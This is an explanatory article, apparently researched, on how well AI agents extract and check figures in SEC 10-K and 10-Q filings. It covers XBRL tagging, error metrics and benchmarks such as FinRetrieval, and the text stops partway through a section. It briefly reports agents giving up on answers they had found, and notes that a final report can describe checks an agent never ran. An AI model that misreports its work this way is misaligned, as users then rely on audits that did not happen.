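# How reliable are AI agents at auditing financial filings?

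## Filings, agents and the measures of reliability

Companies listed on US stock exchanges file their accounts in annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Analysts, auditors and regulators have long used software to extract numbers from these reports and test them, and they now also use AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses what to look up, read or calculate before it answers. The language model itself, as distinct from the software that runs the loop, is called the backbone model.

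The reliability of such a system depends a good deal on what "auditing" means. A system can be excellent at copying the right revenue figure out of a report while its warnings that a report is wrong are nearly useless.

### What the filings contain

Public companies file annual reports on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. The SEC's guide for investors, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, explains the 10-K's items, which follow a fixed order. Item 1 describes the business, Item 1A the risks, and Item 7 gives management's account of the results. Item 8 contains the financial statements and the notes that explain them. An independent accountant audits these statements, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify the whole report. The SEC reviews every public company's statements at least once every three years, but it does not vouch for their accuracy.

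Companies file a 10-Q after each of the first three quarters but not the fourth, so a reader usually has to calculate fourth-quarter revenue by subtracting the nine-month total from the annual total. The 10-Q is shorter than the 10-K and, as the Reynolds Center for Business Journalism's *How to read a 10-K* (2020) points out, unaudited. In May 2026 the SEC proposed making the 10-Q optional by letting companies report every six months on a new Form 10-S, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). This was still a proposal when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) in late November.

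The three statements that matter most here are the balance sheet, the income statement and the cash flow statement. The SEC's guide for beginners describes the balance sheet as what a company owns and owes at a fixed point in time, while the other two cover a period. The example used to show how they fit together is Northfold Lifts, an invented company that repairs lifts and holds no inventory. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and brackets mark subtractions.

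| Income statement, 2025 | | Cash flow statement, 2025 | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 500 | Net income | 50 |
| Cost of sales | (300) | Depreciation added back | 20 |
| Gross profit | 200 | Increase in receivables | (10) |
| Operating expenses, including depreciation of 20 | (130) | Cash from operations | 60 |
| Interest | (6) | Purchase of equipment | (35) |
| Tax | (14) | Loan repayment | (5) |
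| Net income | 50 | Dividends | (15) |
| | | Net change in cash | 5 |

| Balance sheet at 31 December | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 45 | 40 |
| Receivables (money customers owe) | 70 | 60 |
| Equipment, after depreciation | 215 | 200 |
| Total assets | 330 | 300 |
| Loan | 95 | 100 |
| Share capital | 80 | 80 |
| Retained earnings | 155 | 120 |
| Total liabilities and equity | 330 | 300 |

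Net income of 50 is the last line of the income statement and the first line of the cash flow statement. *Using Financial Statements to Evaluate Investment Opportunities*, from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, explains that the cash flow statement then adds back expenses that took no cash, such as wear on equipment, and ends with the net change in cash. That change, 5, is the difference between the two cash balances on the balance sheet. Equipment rises from 200 to 215 because Northfold bought 35 of equipment and recorded 20 of wear. Retained earnings, the profit the company has kept over the years, rise by 35, which is the year's profit of 50 less the dividend of 15.

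A check on that last link can easily flag correct accounts. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026), a test of whether language models can tell wrong statements from correct ones, lists a mismatch between net income and the change in retained earnings as one type of error. Applied literally, that rule would flag Northfold for a difference of 15, although nothing in its accounts is wrong. A checker has to allow for the dividend and, in more complicated companies, for share buybacks and restatements.

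### Tagged data

A reader of Northfold's income statement sees "50" in the 2025 column, with amounts in millions of dollars, according to the page heading. Software needs those details attached to the number, and XBRL (Extensible Business Reporting Language) is the machine-readable format that attaches them with tags. Companies must use a version called Inline XBRL for the financial statements and notes in both the 10-K and the 10-Q. The SEC's *Inline XBRL* page explains that this version puts the tags inside the document people read, so companies don't have to prepare a separate data file.

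The basic unit of data in a tagged filing is the fact. According to the SEC's *EDGAR XBRL Guide* (2024), named after the agency's public filing database, a numeric fact has a concept, a period, a business entity, a unit of measure and a stated number of decimal places. People usually use "tag" to mean the concept's name. Northfold's profit would be a fact with the concept NetIncomeLoss, the period January to December 2025, the unit US dollars and the value 50,000,000. A fact can also have other dimensions, such as geography. If $120 million of Northfold's $500 million revenue came from Canada, the Canadian figure would have the same concept, period and unit as total revenue, and only a geographic label would distinguish it. A fact without such a label refers to the whole company.

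Two small details cause a lot of trouble. The first is scale. The page shows 50, and with a scale of 6, the software multiplies it by a million. A separate attribute, "decimals", gives the accuracy of the value, but XBRL International, the consortium behind the standard, warns in *Precision, Decimals and Units 1.0* that people sometimes mistake it for a scaling factor. A program that made this mistake could multiply Northfold's profit, already converted to 50 million dollars, by a million again and get 50 trillion.

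The other is sign. Under XBRL International's *Inline XBRL Part 0* (2026), the brackets or dash that mark a negative number on the page stay outside the tag, and only a separate sign attribute can make the tagged value negative. Northfold's equipment purchase appears on the page as (35), but the usual concept for it is a payment, so the tagged value is plus 35. Both are correct, and an agent that mixes figures from the page with figures from the data has to track which source each came from.

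Filers make the same kinds of mistakes. *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data*, published by the law firm Davies while Inline XBRL was still a proposal, lists common tagging errors, including positive numbers tagged as negative, amounts given in billions instead of millions, and custom tags for items that already had a standard one. EDGAR runs automatic checks before it accepts a submission, but according to the SEC's guide, only failures classed as errors can hold up a filing; warnings do not. The guide also rightly calls a fact an assertion by the filer, since even a perfectly tagged number can be false.

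Tags also have arithmetic relations. Gross profit equals revenue minus cost of sales, so a calculation relation links the three tags and gives revenue and cost of sales a weight each. The SEC permits only weights of 1, for adding, and −1, for subtracting, according to *A Calculated Risk*, a page by the filing-software vendor CompSci Resources. XBRL US, the standard's American organisation, notes that filers must supply these relations for the calculations their filings show. Software can then add up the facts and report any total that does not match.

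Even this simple test raises false alarms. Two costs of 33.4 million add up to 66.8 million, but a page in whole millions shows 33, 33 and a total of 67. A 2023 revision of the calculation rules allows for such rounding, but XBRL International says the revised check can still raise false alarms when some facts are missing. If Northfold left its equipment untagged, the software would add cash and receivables, get 115, and report a conflict with total assets of 330. Calculation relations also cannot span periods or dimensions, so they cannot express that opening cash of 40 plus a change of 5 must equal closing cash of 45, or that Canadian and US revenue must add up to the total.

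### How an agent works through a filing

Suppose someone asks an agent to find Northfold's free cash flow in 2025 (cash from operations less spending on equipment) and flag anything in the statements that does not tie. The right answer is 25, with no flags. The agent has seven steps to complete, though it may return to earlier ones.

1. It finds the document. It can pick a company with a similar name, the wrong fiscal year (some companies' fiscal 2025 ends in January 2026), or an original report that an amendment has since replaced. Some of what it wants may not be there at all: many companies leave executive pay and audit fees to the proxy statement, which typically follows a month or two after the 10-K.

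2. It locates the table. The same words recur all over a 10-K. Management's discussion may present an "adjusted" profit that departs from the accounting rules, and the notes break revenue down by segment, so a text search for "net income" or "revenue" finds plausible numbers in the wrong places. Length makes this worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FINAUDITING*, built a test from tagged filings, and even after they had cut the filings down to single statements their cases averaged more than 33,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text.

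3. It reads the value. The classic slip is the neighbouring column, which gives 60 for Northfold's receivables instead of 70. In a third-quarter 10-Q the income statement shows three months and nine months side by side, and both columns have the same end date.

4. It normalises the value, that is, converts it to a common unit, scale and sign. Thousands become millions here, and payments become receipts.

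5. It calculates. If the agent has stored the equipment purchase as −35 and then subtracts it, free cash flow comes out at 95. The arithmetic is flawless and the answer is nearly four times too high. It may also use another definition of free cash flow than the one in the request.

6. It decides whether to flag. A flag is the system's statement that a figure, a relation or a whole filing appears to be wrong. If the agent tolerates no difference at all, it will flag rounding; if it tolerates too much, it will pass over real errors. It may also treat a line that the company does not report as a line that is missing.

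7. It reports. The final answer can drop a unit or a caveat, or describe a check that the agent never ran.

The first four steps make up extraction, which means taking a stated value from a filing with the right company, period, unit, scale and definition. Scoring only the final answer doesn't show which step failed. Wang and colleagues therefore count three kinds of failure separately in their arithmetic task: output that breaks the required format, a wrong value taken from the filing, and a wrong calculation from a correctly extracted value. These separate counts are more useful than a single accuracy figure for repairing a system.

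An error in one step can also cause a different kind of error in a later step. The agent that read 60 for receivables adds up the assets, gets 320 instead of the stated total of 330, and tells the user that Northfold's balance sheet contains an error, although the balance sheet is correct.

### Extraction, consistency and misreporting

Extraction has a right answer that anyone can look up in the filing. If Northfold's 10-K gives revenue of 500, the right answer is 500, whether or not Northfold earned that much.

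Checking consistency means checking whether the figures agree with one another. Panda argues that this deserves its own tests, because answering a question requires one correct result, while verification requires systematically checking many relations that must all hold at once. Most older financial benchmarks consist of questions. A high score on them is some evidence that a model can find and combine numbers, but rather little evidence that it would notice a number inconsistent with the others.

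Judging that a company may be misreporting is harder still, because false accounts can be consistent. Suppose 30 of Northfold's revenue came from invoices to customers who do not exist. Nobody will pay them, so the 30 stays in receivables. Profit and retained earnings are too high by the same amount (leaving tax aside), but cash is right and every total in the two tables still adds up, so a consistency check finds nothing. A pattern such as receivables growing faster than sales might reveal the problem, but it is only grounds for suspicion, because a company that has just won a large customer on generous payment terms can look much the same. Many inconsistencies, meanwhile, are tagging errors that don't reflect any misreporting.

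None of the three is a statutory audit, the legally required examination by an independent accountant. Auditors also test evidence from outside the filing. They ask banks to confirm balances and customers to confirm what they owe, inspect contracts, count stock, and examine the controls used in producing the numbers. An auditor who wrote to Northfold's invented customers would have a fair chance of catching the fraud, but an agent that has only the 10-K cannot contact anyone, however good its backbone model is.

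### Counting right and wrong flags

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is the most quoted measure and often the least informative. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 filings contain an error, and a system flags 116 of the 1,000.

| | Contains an error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

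Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain an error, here 20 of 1,000 filings, or 2%. Recall is the share of errors that the system flags, 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of correct cases that it flags, 98 of 980, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that contain an error, 18 of 116, or about 16%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, 900 of 1,000, or 90%, even though about five in six flags are wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate, because only 2% of the filings contain an error.

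One formula links the four measures:

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all filings that are wrong and flagged, 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The second term in the denominator is the share that are correct but flagged anyway, 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. Dividing 0.018 by the sum of the two, 0.116, gives the same 16%. Correct filings outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 in this example, so a false positive rate of only 10% produces more than five times as many false flags as correct ones. For half the flags to be right at this recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8%.

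Prevalence depends on the set of filings, and whoever builds a test can choose it. Panda's main comparison uses 105 sets of statements, 62 with a planted error and 43 clean ones, which contain none, so the prevalence is 59%. On this mix, the system in the table would have a precision of 93% with the same recall and false positive rate. A program that flagged everything would have a precision of 59% and perfect recall, but its flags would not separate statements with errors from clean ones. A high prevalence is reasonable in a test, because one with two errors in a hundred cases would measure recall very badly. But the resulting precision does not carry over to ordinary filings. Estimating precision there requires putting the recall and false positive rate back into the formula with a realistic prevalence, and even this assumes that real errors are about as easy to spot as the planted ones.

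Whether errors are counted per figure or per filing matters as much, because an agent that reads 99% of figures correctly can still produce flags that are mostly wrong. Suppose a full consistency check needs 20 figures and the agent misreads 1% of figures, independently of one another. It would read all 20 correctly in about 82% of filings (0.99 to the twentieth power) and misread at least one in the other 18%. If every misreading broke a relation being checked, the false positive rate per filing would be 18%. At 2% prevalence and 90% recall, only about one flag in eleven would then be right.

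### Who knows the right answers

Filling in any cell of that table requires already knowing which filings are wrong. The validation problem is getting these known answers, called the ground truth, from a source other than the system under test. A second opinion from the same model will not do, since it may well misread a filing in the same way. For extraction, a person has to open each filing, find the figure and write it down, which is the laborious work the agent was meant to save. For consistency, someone has to check all the relations and also confirm that the statements labelled clean contain no errors. For misreporting, the answer may come years later, through a restatement or an enforcement case, or never, and an undiscovered fraud is recorded in the data as a correct filing. Test builders have found ways to reduce this work. Panda plants the errors, so the answers are known from the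 start, but a number that a program has shifted by a few per cent may not resemble the mistakes that companies make. Wang and colleagues use real filings and take their answers from the messages of existing rule-based checks, which limits the test to errors that a simpler program had already found.

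## Looking up a single figure: the FinRetrieval test

Extraction is the easiest of these tasks to test, because data companies already pay people to copy figures out of filings. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) uses one company's collection of these figures to measure how often an AI agent finds a single requested number. Both authors work for Daloopa, which owns the collection and sells access to it, and their test compares agents that can query Daloopa's data with agents that can't. They disclose this, and they published the questions, the answers and every tool call, so others can check their work. However, Daloopa still has a commercial interest in showing that agents do much better with its data.

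### How Kim and Huang built the test

Software picked a company, with equal odds of a US or non-US one, then one of six categories (such as cash flow or management's forecasts), then a line item and a period. It collected the neighbouring rows of the database and a screenshot of the source document with the right cell highlighted. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote a question from this material. One of the 500 questions is how much amortization of intangible assets Stryker, a medical-device maker, included in its operating expenses in fiscal 2020, and the answer is $472 million. Kim and Huang left out figures that software had tagged without a human check and figures that Daloopa had calculated rather than copied, so every answer can be traced to a cell in a company document. These documents are not all 10-Ks or 10-Qs, because the companies come from 41 countries and Daloopa also takes figures from earnings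 releases and investor presentations.

Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Pro from Google each ran in four configurations: with web search alone or with Daloopa's data as well, and with extended reasoning on or off (Gemini's can only be turned down, not off). Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, ran only in the two configurations with Daloopa's data, for a total of 14 configurations. Each agent used its maker's own software and web search tool and had two minutes per question. All of these models now have successors.

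| Accuracy on 500 questions | Web only | Web only, reasoning | With Daloopa data | With Daloopa data, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.0% | 19.8% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.0% | 69.2% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.2% | 70.8% | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 81.8% | 86.0% |

With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest in the table when it had the data and lowest when it didn't. Gemini 3 Pro lost only 21 points without the data. With both data and reasoning, the three large models scored within 1.6 points of one another, which is inside the margin of error for 500 questions.

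An agent with Daloopa's data hardly has to read a filing, because people at Daloopa have already found the table, read the cell and recorded the unit. The agent needs one call to find the company, one to search for the line item and one to fetch the value for a period. It still has to choose the right line and period. Claude's first search for a line item returned the right one for 87% of questions, and 92.9% of its answers to those questions were correct, compared with 76.6% for the rest. So the 90.8% measures how well the agent queries a clean database, and it is weak evidence of how well the same agent would read a 10-K.

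The design also favours the agents with the data tool because the same database supplied both the tool and the answer key. Every answer is therefore available through the tool, but might not be on the web. And if a Daloopa analyst had copied a figure wrongly, an agent would be marked right for repeating the mistake and wrong for finding the true figure in the filing. The human checks presumably make this rare, but Kim and Huang traced 22 wrong answers to faults in the source data, such as mislabelled items.

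### Why Claude did so badly with web search

Kim and Huang attribute about 35 points of Claude's 71-point gap to giving up. Claude often found a relevant figure and then kept searching until time ran out, or declined to answer. Daloopa's own summary of the study describes a question about Alcoa's forecast of its maintenance costs. Claude found the correct figure, $10 million, in a search result, ran five more searches to confirm it, and then reported that it could not find the amount. Kim and Huang attribute the other 36 points to Claude's search tool, which returned only short extracts from each result, while the Google and OpenAI agents could open whole pages and read tables in PDFs.

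This split is a rough estimate. Kim and Huang report that Claude gave up 55% of the time, but Daloopa's summary describes the same 55% as a share of Claude's failures, which would be 44% of all questions. Getting 35 points from either figure requires an assumption about how many of the abandoned answers would have been right, and the 36 points are the remainder. An appendix to the paper also describes snippets as a limit on every maker's search tool, which contradicts the main text.

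The two causes are also hard to separate, since an agent that can't open a document has good reason to distrust a number in a snippet. Claude's caution was arguably justified. If it answered every question except those where it gave up, it stated a figure for between 225 and 280 questions and got 99 right, so most of its figures were wrong. FinRetrieval's accuracy score treats a missing answer and a wrong one alike, but an auditor only loses time over a missing figure, while a wrong one can lead to a false flag.

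Giving Claude a tool that opens whole documents would have been a direct test. In *Finance Agent Benchmark*, Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) had given every model the same tools for research in SEC filings, including one that extracts the full text of a web page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, came within a point of first place. This is some evidence that the search tool mattered more than the model in FinRetrieval, though it comes from a different model and different questions.

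### Wrong periods

The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with data and reasoning, failed 46 times, and Kim and Huang traced each failure to a cause. They also sorted the failures of all eight configurations that had the data.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Best configuration | All eight with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | 29 | 213 |
| Wrong line item | 9 | 83 |
| Wrong sign | 1 | 35 |
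| Other agent errors | 7 | 170 |
| Total | 46 | 501 |

Confusion about periods accounts for 63% of the best system's failures. These failures typically involve companies whose fiscal year does not end in December. Suppose a user wants the revenue of Harune Lifts, an invented Japanese company, for the fiscal year that ended on 31 March 2023.

| Period | Label by closing year | Label in Daloopa's database | Revenue (billion yen) |
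|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 to March 2022 | 2022 | 2021FY | 40 |
| April 2022 to March 2023 | 2023 | 2022FY | 44 |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 2024 | 2023FY | 50 |

The right answer is 44. The agent labels the fiscal year by the calendar year in which it ended and queries 2023FY, but Daloopa labels it by the calendar year in which it began, so the agent gets 50. That figure is from the right company and line item, but it is for the following year and is 14% too high.

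In the best configuration, accuracy was about 96% for companies with December year-ends, in the US and elsewhere, but 65% for those with March year-ends. The 65% figure is rough because it comes from only 17 questions, but the direction is plausible. Year-ends other than December can cause errors for US companies too. The gun maker Smith & Wesson ends its year in April, so its fourth quarter of fiscal 2015 ended in April 2015, but some agents looked up October to December 2015. Agents can also retrieve the wrong forecast, because Daloopa stores forecasts under the period in which the company announced them. A query for the quarter that the software company Domo was forecasting returned a later forecast of $60 million instead of the earlier one of $56.5 million.

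Kim and Huang blame the tool's undocumented labels, not the models' reasoning, and estimate that better documentation could address nearly two-thirds of the remaining errors. They may well be right, but they did not rerun the test with better documentation. For SEC filings, a simpler precaution is to have the agent select figures by date. A tagged fact carries its actual start and end dates, so the agent doesn't need to guess what "2023" means.

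Fiscal-year labels can also make the answer key debatable. In an earlier test of chatbots, Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*, one question asked for the overseas building backlog of Hazama Ando, a Japanese construction company, at the end of fiscal 2022. The chatbot Grok 4 gave 14,569 million yen as the figure for the year ended March 2023, which it labeled FY2022. Daloopa counted that year as fiscal 2023 and marked the answer wrong. But under the convention that Kim and Huang describe for Daloopa's database, the year ended March 2023 is 2022, which matches Grok's label. The question would have had only one right answer if it had given the closing date.

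### Units, scale, signs, rounding and definitions

Errors of scale are rare in FinRetrieval, probably because the database states the scale, but they are common when a model has to read the page itself. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten open models, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, on 1,000 questions about recent 10-Ks and 10-Qs. Each model received three pages and had to return a value, its scale, the page number and a word-for-word quote containing the number. A program then checked that the quote was on the page and contained the value. Nandula took the correct answers from the companies' own XBRL tags, not from a model's output.

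The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave the right figure with valid evidence for 82.7% of the questions that had an answer. Pooled over all ten models, accuracy was 79% for current-period figures in the main statements, but only 46% for business segments and 41% for numbers in running text. The models also produced 944 wrong values that passed every check. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were for the wrong item.

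A scale error can get through because the units are often stated outside the quoted line. In the Northfold example, a model could quote "Revenue 500" correctly and still report $500, because "in millions" appears only in the page heading. A figure from the wrong column can get through too, because the column headings are also outside the line. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line, which has four figures, but returned −2,874 million dollars instead of the neighbouring 3,145. Nandula suggests that a stronger check would also require the column header and the statement of units. Larger models surely make fewer such mistakes, so the proportions are more useful than the rates, though the proportions may also differ for larger models.

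Plus and minus signs are hard for graders as well as agents. Nandula did not grade them because companies display negative numbers inconsistently. Kim and Huang graded them and counted 35 sign errors. As with Northfold's equipment purchase, the right sign depends on whether the question is about a payment or a cash flow.

One question in Daloopa's chatbot test involves both rounding and definition. It asked for the 2022 adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, further adjusted by management) of the Brazilian education company YDUQS, which was 1,458.7 million reais. Grok 4 answered 1,459, which is off by 0.02%, and Daloopa counted it as wrong because the test required an exact match. Claude Opus 4.1 found an EBITDA of 1.33 billion reais, about 9% too low, but noticed that this was not the adjusted figure and declined to give it as the answer. Answering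 with that real but unadjusted figure would have been the same kind of mistake as the wrong line items in FinRetrieval, such as gross production in place of net production.

The tolerance for rounding can change a score a lot. ChatGPT scored 64.2% in that test on exact match and 76.2% when Daloopa accepted answers within 1%. Part of such a rise may come from counting fewer questions. Claude without the database refused 159 of the 500 questions, so it could have answered at most 68% of them correctly, yet Daloopa reports 86.3% for it within a tolerance of 20%. The looser scores evidently leave out at least some refusals. Even 1% is generous for auditing, because an answer for Northfold's total assets of $330 million could be off by $3 million and still count as correct.

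Agents also make mistakes by calculating a figure they only needed to copy. Kim and Huang describe agents that retrieved the correct value for a fiscal half-year but then spread it across calendar periods, particularly when reasoning was turned on.

### Grading by a language model

GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models tested, graded all 7,000 answers in FinRetrieval. Given the question, the correct answer and the agent's response, it had to extract the agent's figure, convert the units, allow for words such as "outflow" that imply a minus sign, and decide whether the values matched. This is far easier than finding the figure, and a capable model should rarely get it wrong. But if a response contains both a quarterly and an annual figure, the grader has to decide which one is the agent's answer, and it may favour the one that matches the correct answer in its prompt.

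Kim and Huang manually reviewed the 524 answers that the grader had marked wrong in the eight configurations with Daloopa's data. They found and corrected 13 scoring mistakes (2.5%), mostly involving ambiguous signs, inconsistent rounding tolerance, and responses that gave the value in several formats. They acknowledge that they did not check the roughly 3,500 answers marked right.

Rechecking only the failed answers can only bias the score upwards. Every correction changed a mark from wrong to right, while any wrong answer that the grader passed still counts as right. Suppose the grader was also mistaken about 2.5% of the answers it passed. Then about 11 of Claude's 454 right answers would be wrong, and its accuracy would be 88.6% instead of 90.8%. The grader's real error rate on these answers could be much lower, and checking a sample of them by hand would have given an estimate. The questions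 have the same problem. Kim and Huang dealt with faulty ones they found when analysing failures, but they would not have noticed a faulty question that the agents happened to answer as expected.

The researchers reviewed no failures from the web-only configurations, so any correct answers wrongly marked as failures there remain uncorrected. If 2.5% of Claude's 401 web-only failures were actually correct, its score would rise by 2 points, which is small compared with the 71-point gap. There is also little sign that GPT-5.2 favoured its own answers, since it finished last of the three large models when given data and reasoning. The paper's accuracy table implies 534 wrong answers after the corrections, while its text gives 524 before them, but this discrepancy is negligible among 4,000 answers.

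### Longer research in SEC filings

Analysts do more with a filing than find one number. Bigeard and colleagues, mostly at Vals AI, a startup that evaluates language models, had finance professionals write 537 questions that required research in SEC filings. A second expert reviewed each question. Some questions need a single figure, and others need a comparison across companies or a small financial model. Agents could search the web and EDGAR, store pages, and extract information from them.

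Longer answers are graded against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain. One question is about the change in gross profit per car at the online dealer Carvana. Its rubric has five points: $2,852 in 2019, $7,196 in 2024, the annual growth rate of 20.3%, and two reasons for the rise. A language model checks each point separately and looks for anything that contradicts the expert's answer. This is harder than matching two numbers because the grader has to decide, for example, whether "better use of technology" amounts to the expert's second reason.

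The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, scored 46.8%, averaged over nine categories of question. Each question took it about three minutes and cost $3.79, compared with 17 minutes and $25.66 for a human expert. Expert questions can also be faulty. The paper's example of an easy lookup is Salesforce's revenue for the quarter ended 31 December 2024, but Salesforce has no such quarter because its fiscal year ends on 31 January.

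Scores have since risen considerably. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.4% on a revised version, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*. Vals AI then made the test harder in *Finance Agent v2*, with more questions that combine several documents and stricter limits on rounding. At the end of October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led the v2 results page with 65.4%, compared with 58.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 53.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Because v2 is harder, the similar top scores on the two versions don't mean that progress stopped. Vals AI has since replaced v2 with v2.1 and no longer runs v2 on new models.

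The 65.4% includes partial credit. An answer scores zero if it misses any of the rubric's essential points, but keeps part of its score if it misses only lesser ones. Gemini 4 Argon got every point right on 55.8% of questions. Results also vary widely by type of work. The best score was 81.8% for extracting and calculating reported figures, 60.5% for adjustments, where differences of definition matter most, and 34.5% for financial modelling. Three language models from different companies grade the answers together, which should reduce the effect of any one model's bias toward its own style, though all three could still mark the same mistake as correct.

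These scores are probably a better guide than FinRetrieval to how current agents perform with real 10-Ks and 10-Qs, because the agents have to find and read the documents themselves.

### A right number from the wrong passage

An answer can also match the answer key by luck. Northfold spent 35 on equipment in 2025, and its retained earnings also rose by 35. If an agent looking for the equipment purchase read the change in retained earnings instead, a grader that compares only numbers would mark it correct. The following year, the two figures would differ and the grader would catch the same mistake.

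Filings offer many such opportunities within a single report, across successive years and across comparable companies. *FinRank* (Mansouri, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a search system finds the passage that supports an answer. The researchers wrote 1,185 questions by hand about the 10-Ks and 10-Qs of 22 companies. For each question, they recorded the supporting passages and similar passages from another section, period or company that a system could easily confuse with them.

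Mansouri and colleagues tested search components, which rank passages for a language model to read, rather than complete agents. Even a model with seven billion parameters placed only 44.8% of the supporting evidence among its ten highest-ranked passages. One model adapted to finance did 9.7 points worse than BM25, a decades-old method that essentially matches words. When a system had to choose between a supporting passage and a wrong one, its accuracy was 13 to 20.5 percentage points lower if the wrong passage resembled the supporting one than if it was random. Tests that use random wrong passages therefore make retrieval look easier than it is. A complete agent can search again when the first results look poor, so its final answers may be better than these figures suggest.

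In an audit, the source of a number matters as much as its value. Suppose an agent has to check that the revenue in management's discussion agrees with the income statement, and the figure is 520 in the discussion but 500 in the income statement. If the agent takes both numbers from the income statement, it will wrongly report a match.

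## Extracting 25 fields from 10,000 filings

A financial database needs many figures from each filing, and one wrong figure can make every total that depends on it wrong. In a study published in March 2026, Kulkarni and Kulkarni had agents extract 25 types of field, covering governance, executive pay and financial results, from 10,000 SEC filings. These included 10-Ks, 10-Qs and 8-Ks (short reports of important events between the regular filings).

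The backbone models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, all from 2024, so the scores are outdated, though the comparison between ways of organising agents is less so.

### Four arrangements of agents

In the sequential arrangement, each agent does one step and passes its output to the next. Because the order is fixed, an agent that needs a number from an earlier section may be unable to go back for it. In the parallel arrangement, several agents read the filing at once, each looking for different fields, and a final step merges their answers. In the supervised arrangement, a lead agent assigns fields to workers and has them try again when an answer looks doubtful.

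The self-correcting arrangement adds a loop. After the agents have extracted the fields, the system runs three checks and sends failures back for another try:

- Format: revenue has to be a number, and a date has to be a date.
- Consistency between fields: total assets, for example, have to equal liabilities plus equity.
- Support in the source: the filing's text has to contain evidence for the value.

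Kulkarni and Kulkarni scored the results mainly by field-level F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of returned values that are right, and recall is the share of values in the answer key that the system found. F1 equals twice the number of right values divided by the sum of the number returned and the number in the key. If the key has 25 values and an agent returns 24, of which 23 are right, F1 is 46/49, or 0.939.

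| Arrangement, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Field-level F1 | Tokens per filing | Median seconds per filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.903 | 146,160 | 38.7 |
| Parallel | 0.914 | 172,930 | 21.3 |
| Supervised | 0.929 | 203,120 | 46.2 |
| Self-correcting | 0.943 | 321,610 | 74.1 |

The self-correcting loop cost $0.430 per filing, 2.3 times the sequential arrangement's $0.187. If 1 minus F1 is roughly the share of fields that are wrong, the loop cut the error rate from 9.7% to 5.7%. For a filing with all 25 fields, that means about one fewer error for an extra 24 cents, which is cheap if a person would otherwise have to find the error.

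Much of the supervised arrangement's gain also seems to come from retrying doubtful fields. It scored 0.908 without retries, barely above the sequential arrangement, and 0.929 with one retry.

The loop's advantage also depends on enough computing power. On a fixed cluster, its F1 fell to 0.871 at 100,000 filings a day, the lowest of the four, because time limits cut off the corrections.

### Field accuracy and document accuracy

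Even with the self-correcting loop, only 75.8% of filings had every field right, compared with 94.3% accuracy on individual fields. If errors in the 25 fields were independent, only about 23% of filings (0.943 to the 25th power) would have had every field right.

The errors seem to cluster in a minority of filings. With an error rate of 5.7% across 25 fields, the average filing has 1.4 errors. If all of them fall in the 24.2% of filings that contain any, those filings would average about six errors each, or about a quarter of their fields, and the rest would have none.

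This calculation assumes that every filing contains all 25 fields, which can't be true of an 8-K that only announces a new director. With five fields per filing, independent errors would leave about 75% of filings perfect, and there would be no clustering to explain. The number of fields surely varies, so the 23% benchmark is too low, though it's hard to say by how much.

Other tests give mixed evidence on whether errors cluster in the same documents. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, had models extract seven fields from short financial texts. GPT-5 got 94.9% of fields right and 70.0% of documents entirely right. Independent errors would have given 69.3%, so the errors showed almost no clustering. By contrast, Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, found enough clustering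 in receipts and forms to roughly halve the effective sample size. Errors in long filings probably cluster about as much as in receipts and forms, or more, because misunderstanding one table can affect every figure taken from it.

Because errors cluster within filings, checking 25 fields from one filing gives a less precise estimate of an agent's error rate than checking one field from each of 25 filings. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for an estimated error rate of 5.7%, assuming that each filing has 25 fields and that the errors are spread evenly over the 24.2% of filings that have any.

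| How the reviewer picks 1,000 fields | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1 field from each of 1,000 filings | ±1.4 points |
| 5 fields from each of 200 filings | ±1.8 points |
| 25 fields from each of 40 filings | ±3.1 points |

Checking five random fields per filing looks like a good compromise. It would reveal at least one error in about 78% of filings with six errors, and the reviewer could then read the other 20 fields in those filings. The margins would be wider if some bad filings had far more errors than others.

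### Errors that pass every check

Suppose an agent fills in Northfold's 2025 balance sheet from the 2024 column. It reports cash of 40, receivables of 60 and equipment of 200, for total assets of 300. It also reports a loan of 100, share capital of 80 and retained earnings of 120, for total liabilities and equity of 300 as well. Seven of the eight lines are wrong, because only share capital was the same in both years.

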